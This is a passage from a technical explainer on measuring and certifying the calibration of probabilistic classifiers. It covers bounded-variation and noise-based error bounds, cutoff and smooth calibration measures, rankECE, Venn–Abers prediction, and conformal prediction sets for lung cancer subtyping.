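The analyst can compute every term from the data once V is chosen. The fitting margin is by far the largest term, and halving it takes about 16 times as many labels because it shrinks with the fourth root of their number.

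### Noise that makes the calibration function smooth

The other bound needs no assumption about the original η, but it requires changing the model's output. Ciosek and colleagues replace each score with a random draw from a bell-shaped curve centred on it. The width of the curve depends on a bandwidth h, and the draw always stays between 0 and 1.

A noisy score of 0.60 could have come from many original scores, so the true frequency among cases with that noisy score is a weighted average of the original η over nearby scores. Moving from 0.60 to 0.61 shifts the weights gradually, so the average cannot jump. The noise follows the hyperbolic secant curve 1/cosh(x/h), which limits how fast the weights can change. The new calibration function therefore has a slope of at most 1/(2h) and a second derivative of at most 3/(2h²), whatever the original model and population. With h = 1/64, the slope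 is at most 32. Gaussian noise has thinner tails, so the weights on distant scores change faster, and the same argument gives a slope limit of 1/(4h²), or 1,024.

When the slope of η has a known limit, labels at nearby scores help estimate η at a given score. The method computes the estimate η̂ at each score as a weighted average of the labels around it. As before, the upper bound starts with the measured gap between the score and η̂ on the checking set. It then adds an allowance for the error in η̂, which combines how much η could change across the averaging window, given the limits on slope and curvature, with the noise in the labels. Widening the window increases the first part of this allowance but reduces the second. The bound also includes two Bernstein margins to account for the finite size of the checking set.

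The proof has a gap here. The allowance covers the fitted curve's error averaged over all the labels the fitting set could have had, but the theorem is about the one curve the analyst fitted. Suppose every case scores 0.9, the true rate is 0.5, and the two sets have a million labels each. The fitted value is then the observed rate, and the allowance for label noise equals one standard deviation of that rate. In about 13% of draws, the observed rate is far enough above 0.5 to push the bound below the true error of 0.4, even if the stated failure probability is 1%. Noisy scores are never all identical, and when scores are spread out, errors at different points of the curve partly cancel, so the bound is probably safe in practice. The bounded-variation proof doesn't have this problem, because its fitting margin holds for the curve actually fitted.

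The noise method bounds the calibration error of the noisy scores, not the original ones. In the example with ten billion cells, noise of any practical size averages over millions of cells, so the bulges cancel and the noisy scores are almost perfectly calibrated, but the original scores are still off by 0.2 on average. A lender who wants the guarantee has to use the noisy scores in its decisions, so the same applicant may get a different score on each application.

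### How many labels the bounds need

The table shows each method's allowance for error in the fitted curve, calculated with the formulas of Ciosek and colleagues. It assumes an even split between fitting and checking, and α = 0.1. For the bounded-variation method, it also assumes that V = 1 and that the fitted curve varies by 1. For the noise method, it assumes h = 1/64, evenly spread scores, and plain averaging over a window of the best width.

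| Labels | Allowance with bounded variation | Allowance with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 million | 0.056 | 0.014 |

These allowances are added to the measured gap, so with 10,000 labels the bounded-variation method could not certify an error below 0.36 even for a perfectly calibrated model. Ten bins with 5,000 labels keep every output within 0.073 of its true frequency. To reduce the allowance to 0.073, the noise method needs about 70,000 labels and the bounded-variation method about 3.5 million. Both methods bound only the average error, not the error of each output.

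The experimental results match this arithmetic. Ciosek and colleagues report that they can certify the calibration error to within roughly 0.02 using about 10 million labels, though they give 0.01 elsewhere in the paper. They consider this the best result available from methods with a certified bound.

Whether the noise is acceptable depends on how much it harms the model's performance. Ciosek and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They used BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews and spam messages, and a vision transformer to classify images, and they adjusted the training to allow for the noise. At h = 2⁻⁶ (1/64), the AUROC barely changed on any of the three tasks. They recommend choosing the largest h that leaves the AUROC intact.

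Noise can make scores unsuitable for some uses even when AUROC stays stable. Noise with h = 1/64 moves a typical score by about 0.018. That hardly affects whether a spam message ranks above a legitimate one, but it matters to a lender that charges different rates at 3% and 6% default risk.

To test how close the bounds come to the true calibration error, the team simulated data from four made-up calibration functions. The bounds from both of their methods approached the true error as the data grew, as did those from a third certified method that uses bins and a slope limit. The noise method came closest. The ordinary binned estimate, which has no guarantee, did extremely well on three of the functions, but on the fourth its error stayed large even with more data. An analyst with real data can't tell which kind of function applies. On four real datasets (two of product or business reviews,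 one of online comments and one of phishing attempts), the noise method again gave the lowest upper bounds, although the true error there is unknown.

Ciosek and colleagues advise adding noise if possible and assuming bounded variation if not. Without either, they call the problem intractable in practice.

### Testable and actionable measures

Another option is to bound something easier to estimate instead of calibration error. A small value of the substitute is of little use, however, unless it protects the decisions that people base on the scores. Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if, for any distribution, a finite sample can reliably show whether it is small, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions.

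To make the second requirement precise, they consider a person who acts whenever the score reaches a threshold τ. The person's loss is τ for acting when the event doesn't happen, and 1 − τ for failing to act when it does. In the earlier umbrella example, τ is 0.1.

Calibration error is actionable in the strongest sense. Rossellini and colleagues show that someone who knew η and could replace the threshold with any other rule based on the score, such as acting at 0.3 and 0.7 but not at 0.5, would lower the expected loss by no more than the calibration error. If the error is 0.02, the expected loss from trusting the scores is at most 0.02 higher than under the best rule based on them. But calibration error is testable only for models with a limited set of outputs. Rossellini and colleagues also prove that, if outcomes are noisy enough, any procedure that uses n labels and has a distribution-free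 guarantee on calibration error must usually return a model that gives most cases one of at most n² values. The impossibility theorem for scaling methods such as Platt's follows from this result.

### Distance to calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed a measure called the distance to calibration in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). It is the smallest average change to the scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated, and it never exceeds the calibration error. Gopalan and Hu point out that changing the scores by ε on average changes this distance by at most ε, which is not true of calibration error.

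An example from Rossellini and colleagues shows why that stability can be a drawback. An event happens in 75% of cases, and a model gives a score of 0.74 to every case in which it will happen and 0.76 to every other case. Changing all the scores to 0.75 would make the model perfectly calibrated, so its distance to calibration is at most 0.01. But its calibration error is 0.385, because the event always happens when the score is 0.74 and never when it is 0.76.

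A person with a threshold of 0.75 who trusts these scores acts in exactly the wrong cases. Their expected loss is 0.375, while a person who knew what the two scores meant could avoid all loss. Moving the scores closer together can make the distance to calibration arbitrarily small without changing these bad decisions. Distance to calibration is therefore not actionable for someone who trusts the scores.

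Rossellini and colleagues count calibration distance as testable, but Qiao (2026) proves in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even when the whole population is known, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Estimating it from samples to a given accuracy requires a number of labels that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct inputs, a number that is enormous for images or text.

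A much smaller sample is enough to ensure that the distance computed on it doesn't overstate the true distance by more than ε. Qiao shows that this takes on the order of 1/ε³ labels, however many inputs there are. A large distance on the sample is therefore good evidence of miscalibration. A lender would need good evidence of calibration, though, and a small distance doesn't provide it.

Analysts can efficiently estimate the smooth calibration error. It is found by multiplying outcome minus score by a weight that changes only gradually with the score, averaging over the population, and taking the largest result over all such weights. Gopalan and Hu explain that this approximates, up to a constant factor, the smallest distance from calibration compatible with the joint distribution of scores and outcomes. The largest compatible distance can be up to four times the square root of the smallest,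 so if the smallest is 0.0001, the true distance could be as large as 0.04. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* proves that no method that uses only scores and outcomes can avoid a quadratic gap of this kind.

### Cutoff calibration error and thresholds

Cutoff calibration error falls between the other two measures. It is the worst gap over any range of scores, averaged over the whole population, as defined in the credit case. A doctor who treats patients above 80% risk cares whether the scores above 80% are right on average, but rarely cares whether a patient scores 73% or 74%.

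In the example with scores of 0.74 and 0.76, the range below 0.75 contains three-quarters of the cases, each with a score 0.26 too low. The cutoff error is therefore 0.75 × 0.26 = 0.195, even though this failure barely affects the distance to calibration. In the example with ten billion cells, the bulges cancel within any range of ordinary width, so the cutoff error is close to zero although the calibration error is 0.2.

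Rossellini and colleagues prove that the loss from trusting the scores exceeds that of the best monotone rule by at most twice the cutoff error. A rule is monotone if a higher score never changes the decision from acting to not acting. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to such rules by observing that no one would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. In the ten-billion-cell example, a person could exploit the bulges only by acting in some cells and not in their neighbours, and the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons with rules of that kind.

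The usual estimate applies the definition directly to the sample. With probability at least 1 − α, it is within

(20 + √(2·log(1/α))) / √n

of the true cutoff error, for every distribution. The constant of 20 makes this margin large for small samples. With α = 0.1 it is 0.22 for 10,000 labels and 0.022 for a million. A lender with a million fresh labels could certify a cutoff error of 0.05 if the estimate came out at 0.028 or less. If the estimate came out higher, Rossellini and colleagues suggest falling back on a constant forecast, which is certain to pass when the sample is large but has no sharpness. Similar interval-based errors reappear within groups in the case of Meta's production models.

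Rossellini and colleagues also ran 100 simulations in which a logistic regression fitted to 500 cases misspecified the shape of η to varying degrees. When the calibration error was small, no reinterpretation of the scores would have reduced the loss much. The same was true of monotone reinterpretations when the cutoff error was small. Distance to calibration was only noisily related to either reduction.

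### Rounding the scores before deciding

The restriction to monotone rules is open to dispute. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee without it in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. Swap regret is the average amount a person could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by leaving the umbrella at home every day they carried it. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts the forecasts has any swap regret, whatever decision they face.

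They object that monotone rules capture only scores that are too high everywhere or too low everywhere, and miss problems such as overconfidence. Overconfidence is a poor example, because temperature scaling corrects it with a monotone curve. But the objection does apply when the true rate falls as the score rises, as it does between 0.74 and 0.76.

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit swap regret for people who take every score at face value and tend to zero on growing samples from a calibrated forecaster. When every score is different, someone looking back can match each one to its outcome. The researchers ask people to round the scores before deciding, rather than restricting the alternatives that people may regret.

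Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, works as follows.

1. Round each score at random to the multiple of 1/m just above or just below it, with odds that keep the average unchanged.
2. Estimate the largest regret that trusting the rounded scores could cause in any decision, leaving out the part that rounding alone can produce.
3. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, take the larger of this regret and 1/m each time, and report the smallest result.

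If gains and losses are on a scale from 0 to 1, a person who rounds in the same way has a swap regret of at most four times the reported value. For the scores of 0.74 and 0.76, the measure is 0.0625 with m = 16. A person with a threshold of 0.75 who rounds to sixteenths has a swap regret of 0.06, compared with 0.375 for someone who uses the exact scores. Rounding lowers the person's expected loss from 0.375 to about 0.22. Some loss remains because rounding mostly erases the difference between the two scores, and swap regret doesn't count the value of the discarded information.

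The table compares the measures. The rates show how fast an estimate's error shrinks as the number of labels n grows, ignoring constants.

| Measure | Decisions that a small value protects | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Any, with scores taken at face value | No guarantee for all distributions |
| Smooth calibration error | Any, with coarsened scores, but only up to the square root of the value | n^(−1/2) |
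| Cutoff calibration error | Those compared with monotone rules | n^(−1/2) |
| Calibration error after rounding to about n^(1/3) values | Any, if the user rounds too | n^(−1/3) |
| Soft-binned decision loss | Any, if the user rounds too | n^(−1/2), apart from logarithms |

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with their kind of guarantee can improve on n^(−1/2). In their experiments, the soft-binned loss varied least from sample to sample in most settings. It also stayed correlated with swap regret when the best correction to the scores was not monotone, while cutoff error did not. The guarantee depends on users actually rounding, which a lender cannot enforce after passing its scores to someone else.

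### Comparing neighbouring scores

Chatterjee and Barber look for the best substitute for squared calibration error. If two cases have the same score s and independent outcomes Y and Y′, the product (Y − s)(Y′ − s) equals (η(s) − s)² on average, because the independent noise in the two outcomes cancels. Two cases rarely share a score exactly, so Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, uses cases with neighbouring scores and needs no bins. It sorts the cases by score, multiplies the two values of outcome minus score in each pair of neighbours, adds up the products and divides by n.

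On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (T + 1)/n, where n is the number of labels and T is the total variation of η(s) − s, the true rate minus the score. In one of the paper's examples, the true rate alternates between 0.2 above the score and 0.2 below it, in 25 full swings, so the squared error is 0.04. Ten bins capture at most 0.016 of that 0.04, wherever the analyst puts the edges. With 10,000 labels, rankECE averages at least 0.0379.

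In their tests on Amazon reviews, rankECE also came closer to the reference value than the binned estimates did for all four classifiers. The reference value may be inaccurate, because it was also a binned estimate, corrected for noise by the method of Lee and colleagues. Chatterjee and Barber also turn rankECE into a test of perfect calibration that keeps its stated false-alarm rate with any sample of four or more cases.

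With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate lies within √(81·log(2/α)/(32n)) of its average, without any assumption about η. If η never falls, T is at most 2, and these results together give an upper bound on the ordinary calibration error, because that error is at most the square root of the squared calibration error. For a perfectly calibrated model and α = 0.1, the bound is about 0.17 with 10,000 labels, 0.05 with a million and 0.03 with 10 million. These values are roughly half the allowances of the bounded-variation method from Spotify under the same assumption, and computing them doesn't require fitting a curve. For a model whose root-mean-square error is 0.1, 10 million labels would give a bound of about 0.104.

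All of this depends on the limit on T. In the example with ten billion cells, neighbouring cases in a sample of 10,000 almost never share a cell, so the products average to about zero, and rankECE would be close to zero even though the model's scores are off by 0.2.

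## Venn–Abers prediction, which gives two probabilities of which one is calibrated

The guarantees so far all allow some error, such as the tolerance of 0.073 for ten bins of borrowers. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) introduced a method whose guarantee allows no error, however few labels there are, but it gives two probabilities for each new case instead of one. They prove that one of the two is perfectly calibrated, though the user can't tell which.

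### Isotonic regression

Venn–Abers prediction builds on isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels in squared distance. "Abers" comes from the initials of the researchers who introduced isotonic regression.

1. Sort the cases by score, and start with each case's own label as its fitted value.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two into a block and give the block the average of its labels.
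3. Repeat until the values never fall.

Suppose four labelled cases have scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. The labels decrease only once, from 1 at score 0.4 to 0 at score 0.6. Merging those two cases into one block gives fitted values of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Each fitted value is the fraction of positive labels in its block, and the proof below depends on this.

Isotonic regression on its own can be very overconfident. In this example, a single label is enough to give every new case that scores 0.8 or more a probability of exactly 1. Under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, one mistake at a probability of 1 makes the loss infinite. In *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) tested isotonic regression on six models with 1,000 calibration labels, and its log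 loss was infinite for all six.

### Two fits for each new case

Venn–Abers prediction adds the new case to the calibration set before fitting. Because the case's label is unknown, the method fits twice, once with each possible label.

- **With label 0**, the labels in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The 1 at 0.4 merges with the 0 at 0.6 to give 1/2, which is still higher than the 0 at 0.7, so all three form a block with the value 1/3. This is p₀.
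- **With label 1**, the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the cases at 0.4 and 0.6 merge, and the new case keeps the value 1. This is p₁.

The prediction is the pair (1/3, 1). The gap is wide because, with only four labels, the value of one more can change the predicted probability from 1/3 to 1.

Vovk and Petej's original version also retrains the model twice for each new case, once with each label. Vovk and colleagues avoid this by training the model once and keeping the calibration set separate, as in the example. After sorting the calibration scores, they can compute the probability pair for every possible score in advance, then look up the pair for each new case.

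### Why one of the two is calibrated

Let P be the value that matches the true label: p₀ if the label turns out to be 0, and p₁ if it turns out to be 1. The theorem is that

P(Y = 1 | P = p) = p

for every value p that P can take. The probability covers the draw of both the calibration set and the new case, so the guarantee is marginal over calibration sets. Vovk and Petej state it for i.i.d. data, but their proof needs only exchangeability.

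To see why it holds, suppose we know that the five cases have scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and true labels 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, but not which of them is the new one. Under exchangeability, each is the new case with probability 1/5. The table shows what the method would output in each situation.

| Score of the new case | True label | p₀ | p₁ | Matching value P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
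| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The pairs differ, but the matching values all come from a single fit to all five cases with their true labels. P is 1/3 in three equally likely rows, and the label is 1 in one of them, so when P is 1/3, the event happens a third of the time. The same reasoning works for any set of cases, because each fitted value is the fraction of positive labels among the cases that share it.

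The proof doesn't assume that the true frequency rises with the score, or that the model is any good. It does require the model to score the new case and the calibration cases alike. Vovk and Petej give an example where this fails because the same cases are used for both training and calibration. The label is 1 for a third of the cases in one half of the population and for two-thirds in the other. The model gives training cases a score of 0 if they come from the first half and 1 if they come from the second, but it gives every unseen case a score of 2. Every new case then ranks above the whole calibration set, so p₀ is about 2/3 and p₁ is 1, although only half of all cases have the label 1.

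The theorem implies that the overall rate of the event must lie between the average p₀ and the average p₁, and users can check this with labelled data. In the table, the averages are 0.18 and 0.70, and the rate is 0.4, so the condition holds.

### Which value to believe

The user would need to know the label to pick out the calibrated value. Lars van der Laan and Ahmed Alaa describe an extreme case in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*. If every case is in its own bin, the pair is always (0, 1) and the calibrated value is the label itself, so the theorem still holds but the prediction is useless.

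Vovk and Petej accept that a pair is useful only if its two values are close. If the values are 0.31 and 0.32, it hardly matters which one is calibrated, because any number between them is within 0.01 of the calibrated one. In *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, Petej and Vovk (2026) likewise interpret their version of the theorem as approximate calibration when the interval is narrow enough.

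The reply settles which of the two values to use, but not how far both may be from the true frequency. Suppose the model gives every case the same score, the labels are tosses of a fair coin, and 60 of 100 calibration tosses came up heads. Venn–Abers prediction then gives 60/101 and 61/101, or about 0.594 and 0.604. These values differ by only 0.01, but both are about 0.1 above the true probability of heads, 0.5.

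This doesn't contradict the theorem. The matching value is 61/101 either when 60 heads precede a head or when 61 heads precede a tail. Among all such sequences, the last toss is a head 61/101 of the time. But a user who has seen 60 heads knows that the matching value will be 61/101 only if the next toss is a head, so the 61/101 frequency doesn't apply to that toss.

Adding one label to a block of m labels moves its average by about 1/m, while the average typically misses the true rate by an amount proportional to 1/√m. A narrow gap between the two probabilities therefore makes the estimate look more precise than it is. For one of the lender's bins with about 500 borrowers, the gap would be 0.002, while the guaranteed tolerance is 0.073. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), also by van der Laan and Alaa, cites a result that blocks in isotonic regression hold on the order of n^(2/3)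 labels if the true frequency changes smoothly with the score. With 1,000 labels, that suggests blocks of around 100 labels, as in the coin example.

For the same reason, the interval from p₀ to p₁ is not a confidence interval for the true frequency. As the credit-default case showed, a distribution-free 90% interval for continuous scores must usually contain the outcome, which is either 0 or 1, and an interval from 0.594 to 0.604 contains neither. Venn–Abers prediction can give narrow intervals for continuous scores because its guarantee is weaker.

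With enough data, both values approach the true frequency. Van der Laan and Alaa prove that, for i.i.d. data, the fits behind both values become calibrated for the calibration set in hand. Their squared calibration error falls at the rate n^(−2/3) if a function related to η has bounded variation, so halving the root-mean-square error takes about eight times as many labels. The result gives no constants, so a lender can't use it to bound the error at a given sample size.

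### Merging the pair into one probability

Most software and most decisions need a single number. For log loss, Vovk and Petej merge the pair with

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁),

which makes the extra loss from using p instead of the matching value the same whichever label occurs. The pair (1/3, 1) becomes 0.6. The corresponding formula for the Brier score, which *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) also gives, moves the midpoint of the pair towards 1/2 and yields 0.56. The merged value always lies between p₀ and p₁ and is never exactly 0 or 1, so it can't incur an infinite loss.

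The calibration theorem no longer applies once p₀ and p₁ are merged into one probability. For example, if an event never happens, all the calibration labels are 0, so p₀ is 0 and perfectly calibrated, but p₁ and the merged probability are positive. If j calibration cases score higher than the new one, p₁ is 1/(j + 1) and the log-loss formula gives a merged probability of 1/(j + 2). This averages 0.29 with four calibration cases and about 0.006 with 1,000, so this error is small for larger calibration sets.

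The evidence for merged values is therefore empirical. Vovk and colleagues trained six models on 4,000 records from a standard benchmark and calibrated them on 1,000 more. The merged values had lower loss than isotonic regression for every model, under both log loss and the Brier score. The gains in Brier score were mostly small; for logistic regression, the score fell from 0.4417 to 0.4377, on a scale where always answering 0.5 scores 1. The researchers didn't measure calibration directly, and a lower loss can come from greater sharpness as well as better calibration.

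A cross-validated version did better still. It splits the data into several parts, uses each in turn as the calibration set, and combines the resulting pairs of probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover this version either, so Vovk and colleagues use experiments to suggest that it stays calibrated. For actual predictions, Vovk and Petej recommend keeping both probabilities, because the gap between them gives information about uncertainty that is lost when they are merged.

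### Outcomes other than yes or no

Two papers from 2025 show that the proof extends beyond isotonic regression and binary labels. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, 2025) forecast whole distributions, such as the chances that a patient's stay in intensive care will last at most one day, two days and so on. They add the new patient to the data with each possible length of stay in turn, refit each time, and report the band that covers all the resulting distributions. If the fitting procedure is always calibrated on the data it was fitted to, the band contains a distribution that is calibrated for the new patient. As in the binary case, that distribution comes from the refit with the true outcome.

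Allen and colleagues prove this for several kinds of calibration. The strongest requires that, among all cases given the same forecast, outcomes follow the forecast distribution. They show that only procedures that bin the data achieve this on the data used to fit them. Their other new method extends isotonic regression to distributions, and its band is thicker where similar cases are rare. They report that both methods outperformed existing ones at predicting European temperatures and lengths of stay in Swiss intensive care units.

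They also interpret the thickness of the isotonic band as a measure of uncertainty about the forecast distribution itself. The coin example is a reason for caution, because the band from 100 cases without features is again only 0.01 thick.

Van der Laan and Alaa extend the method to any smooth loss function, and to quantiles, where it produces a form of conformal prediction. For a general loss, a prediction is calibrated if no adjustment based on the prediction alone would lower the expected loss. They also develop a version that calibrates across many functions of the features at once, and test it on six datasets with outcomes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average interval was 0.009 wide on a dataset with 4,354 cases and 18 features, and 0.67 wide on one with 797 cases and 101 features.

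On the smaller of the two datasets, the matching value had a calibration error of 0.0055, compared with 0.0209 for ordinary recalibration and 0.0099 for the original model. But van der Laan and Alaa used the true outcomes to pick the matching values, so no user could get that improvement at prediction time.

The method needs another change when outcomes have no known limits, because trying every possible value would make the interval infinite. Petej and Vovk pull extreme outcomes back to the range of the calibration labels and guarantee calibration for the adjusted outcome. With 999 calibration labels, the probability that the new outcome needs no adjustment is at least 99.8%. When they merged the intervals into single predictions, accuracy improved somewhat on larger datasets but not on smaller ones, which they describe as less than they had hoped for.

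### A library that lists its assumptions

Calibrated Explanations is a software library that attaches intervals to a model's predictions and to each feature's contribution. Its documentation page *Calibrated interval semantics* lists the prerequisites, guarantees, assumptions and explicit non-guarantees for each way of using the library. The table compares the page's entries for Venn–Abers classification with the theorem.

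| Entry in the documentation | How it compares with the theorem |
|---|---|
| Calibrate on a held-out split | Matches the version by Vovk and colleagues |
| Outputs are "calibrated class probabilities" with interval bounds | Too strong, since only the matching value is calibrated |
| Calibration and deployment samples are "exchangeable or distribution-matched" | Exchangeability is enough, but matching distributions alone are not |
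| No guarantee under drift or in a new domain | Correct |
| Feature-level intervals are not causal guarantees | Correct, since the theorem covers only the prediction |

The phrase "or distribution-matched" leaves out dependence between cases. Suppose one toss of a fair coin determines all 100 calibration labels and a second toss determines the new label. Every label then has the same distribution. But if the first toss gives 0, the two probabilities are 0 and 1/101, while the new label is 1 half the time.

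Guarantees for predictions do not automatically extend to explanations. Calibrated Explanations warns against presenting explanation-level intervals as formal guarantees for each feature without a separate proof. The library computes these intervals by altering a case's features, and an altered case is not drawn from the same population as the calibration cases.

The list's main weakness is its description of the guarantee. A more accurate entry would state that one of the two bounds is calibrated on average over calibration sets, that the user can't know which, and that the guarantee doesn't extend to a merged value or to separate groups of people. A user who reads "calibrated class probabilities" could reasonably take any single probability the library reports as calibrated, and the bounds as limits on the true risk, but the theorem establishes neither.

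## Cancer subtyping with a stated error rate, and what happens at a new hospital

Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are the two main types of non-small-cell lung cancer, and treatment depends on which one a patient has. Pathologists tell them apart by examining stained tissue, and a model can do the same from a scanned slide. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRUECAM, a wrapper that adds a stated error rate to such a model. It outputs a set of subtypes, and the user chooses how often the set must contain the right one, for example 95% of the time. If the set contains both subtypes, the model has in effect abstained, and a pathologist decides.

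The team has since published the work in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the project, says in its announcement that the method keeps diagnostic error rates "within an acceptable range". The theorem behind the method applies only to the average error rate over many calibration sets and many patients from one population. Patients at a new hospital may belong to a different population.

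### From tissue slide to prediction set

A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles, often thousands of them. In the main version of TRUECAM, an image classifier called Inception-v3 gives each tile a probability for each subtype. Averaging these probabilities over a patient's tiles and slides gives one pair per patient.

TRUECAM makes two changes to this model. It replaces the output layer and constrains the others so that images unlike the training data stay far from them in the network's internal representation, which helps the model recognize unfamiliar slides. It also discards tiles that don't help to distinguish the subtypes, such as inflamed normal tissue. This removed two-thirds of the training tiles and raised accuracy per patient by about 3% on the main dataset and 8% on a second one. Neither change comes with a guarantee.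 The guarantee comes from the last step, split conformal prediction, which turns the probabilities into a set:

1. Set aside n labelled patients who played no part in training.
2. Give each of them a score: 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct subtype.
3. Find the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, score each subtype in the same way and include every subtype that scores no higher than the threshold.

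With 99 patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.7, the set includes every subtype with a predicted probability of at least 0.3. A patient with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets one subtype, and a patient with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both.

The proof uses the earlier argument about ranks. The set contains the true subtype if the new patient's score for it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores, which means that it ranks among the lowest 90 of all 100. If the 100 patients are exchangeable and no scores tie, this happens with probability 90/100. For other values of n and α, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this holds for any score function and any model, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets.

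If the rank in step 3 is larger than n, no threshold exists and every set must contain every subtype. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 calibration patients and a 99% target at least 99. Zhang and colleagues used 100, so their threshold for 99% is the largest of the hundred scores, and a single mislabelled slide could determine it.

A set can also be empty. With a 95% target, the method returned some empty sets for TITAN, a larger pathology model whose error rate was already below 5%, and these brought coverage down towards 95%. A hospital with such a model could choose a stricter target or treat an empty set as an abstention.

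### One calibration set for many patients

The theorem's coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a hospital would probably calibrate once and use the same threshold for thousands of patients. Coverage with that threshold is the share of future patients whose scores fall at or below it. If patients are i.i.d. and scores are continuous, this share follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points.

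In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters on images of colon tissue with nine tissue types. They aimed for 90% coverage and calibrated repeatedly on small samples. With 10 cases per calibration set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. Theory predicts about 20%, because the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and coverage falls below 85% only if all ten come from the lowest 85% of the population, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰. The table gives the theoretical values for other sample sizes.

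| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |

Kladny and colleagues warn that clinicians may take "valid for any sample size" as permission to calibrate on a handful of cases. The warning is fair, but they are too pessimistic when they describe guarantees for a fixed calibration set as useful only when the set is very large. With 99 cases, a hospital that uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th can be about 97% sure that coverage is at least 90%, although its prediction sets will be larger.

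With TRUECAM's 100 calibration patients and a 95% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 2 percentage points. About one calibration set in forty would leave coverage below 90%, making the error rate more than twice the intended 5%.

### Error rates and abstentions

The main test used one slide from each of 941 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a collection from many US institutions. The team trained and tuned the model on 80% of the patients, then divided the remaining 189 into 100 for calibration and 89 for testing. They trained 20 models on different splits and redrew the calibration set 500 times for each. The published figures average over all these draws, as the theorem does, so they don't show how far a hospital with one calibration set might miss the target.

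Without TRUECAM, Inception-v3 misclassified 14 of the 89 test patients. With a 95% target, TRUECAM misclassified fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. With a 99% target, the error rate was 93.8% lower than the original model's, or about one misclassified patient in 89.

A prediction set that contains both subtypes can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on patients who get a single answer. At the 95% target, just under 4 errors amount to 4.4% of all 89 patients but 5.3% of the roughly 74 who got a single answer. The gap grows as the model abstains more often by returning both subtypes. With a 99% target and no tile filter, 1.9% of single answers were wrong, nearly twice the nominal 1%. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits errors across all patients, because this version gave only about 32 of the 89 a correct single answer (a figure derived from the preprint's comparison with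 another model) and abstained on most of the rest.

A pathologist who sees a single subtype on the screen needs to know how often single answers are wrong. The theorem doesn't bound that rate at α, because if the model abstains on a fraction a of patients, the rate can be as high as α/(1 − a).

It is also unclear how much the abstentions help in practice. PolyU quotes the lead researcher as saying that collaboration between the model and pathologists improves efficiency and lightens workloads. But the preprint lists the model's performance when working alongside pathologists as untested, and the hard cases it leaves to them may take longer than average.

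### Coverage and calibrated probabilities

A 95% coverage guarantee does not make the model's probabilities calibrated, because it can hold for a badly overconfident model as well as a calibrated one. For example, temperature scaling with T = 1/2 turns every 0.9 into 0.988 and every 0.6 into 0.69. With two subtypes, this doesn't change the order of the scores, so the threshold still comes from the same calibration patient and every new patient gets the same set of subtypes as before.

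The pathologist would learn more from calibrated probabilities. A calibrated 0.97 applies to the patients who got that score, whereas the 95% is an average over all patients, whether their slides are clear or ambiguous.

The weaker statement requires far fewer assumptions and labels. In the credit case, the lender had to estimate a default rate for every bin, while split conformal prediction estimates only one threshold and keeps the scores continuous.

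### Coverage for each patient

Patients would like a guarantee that applies to them personally. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right for enough older patients. Per-patient coverage would rule this out by requiring the ranges to be right 95% of the time for every combination of patient features.

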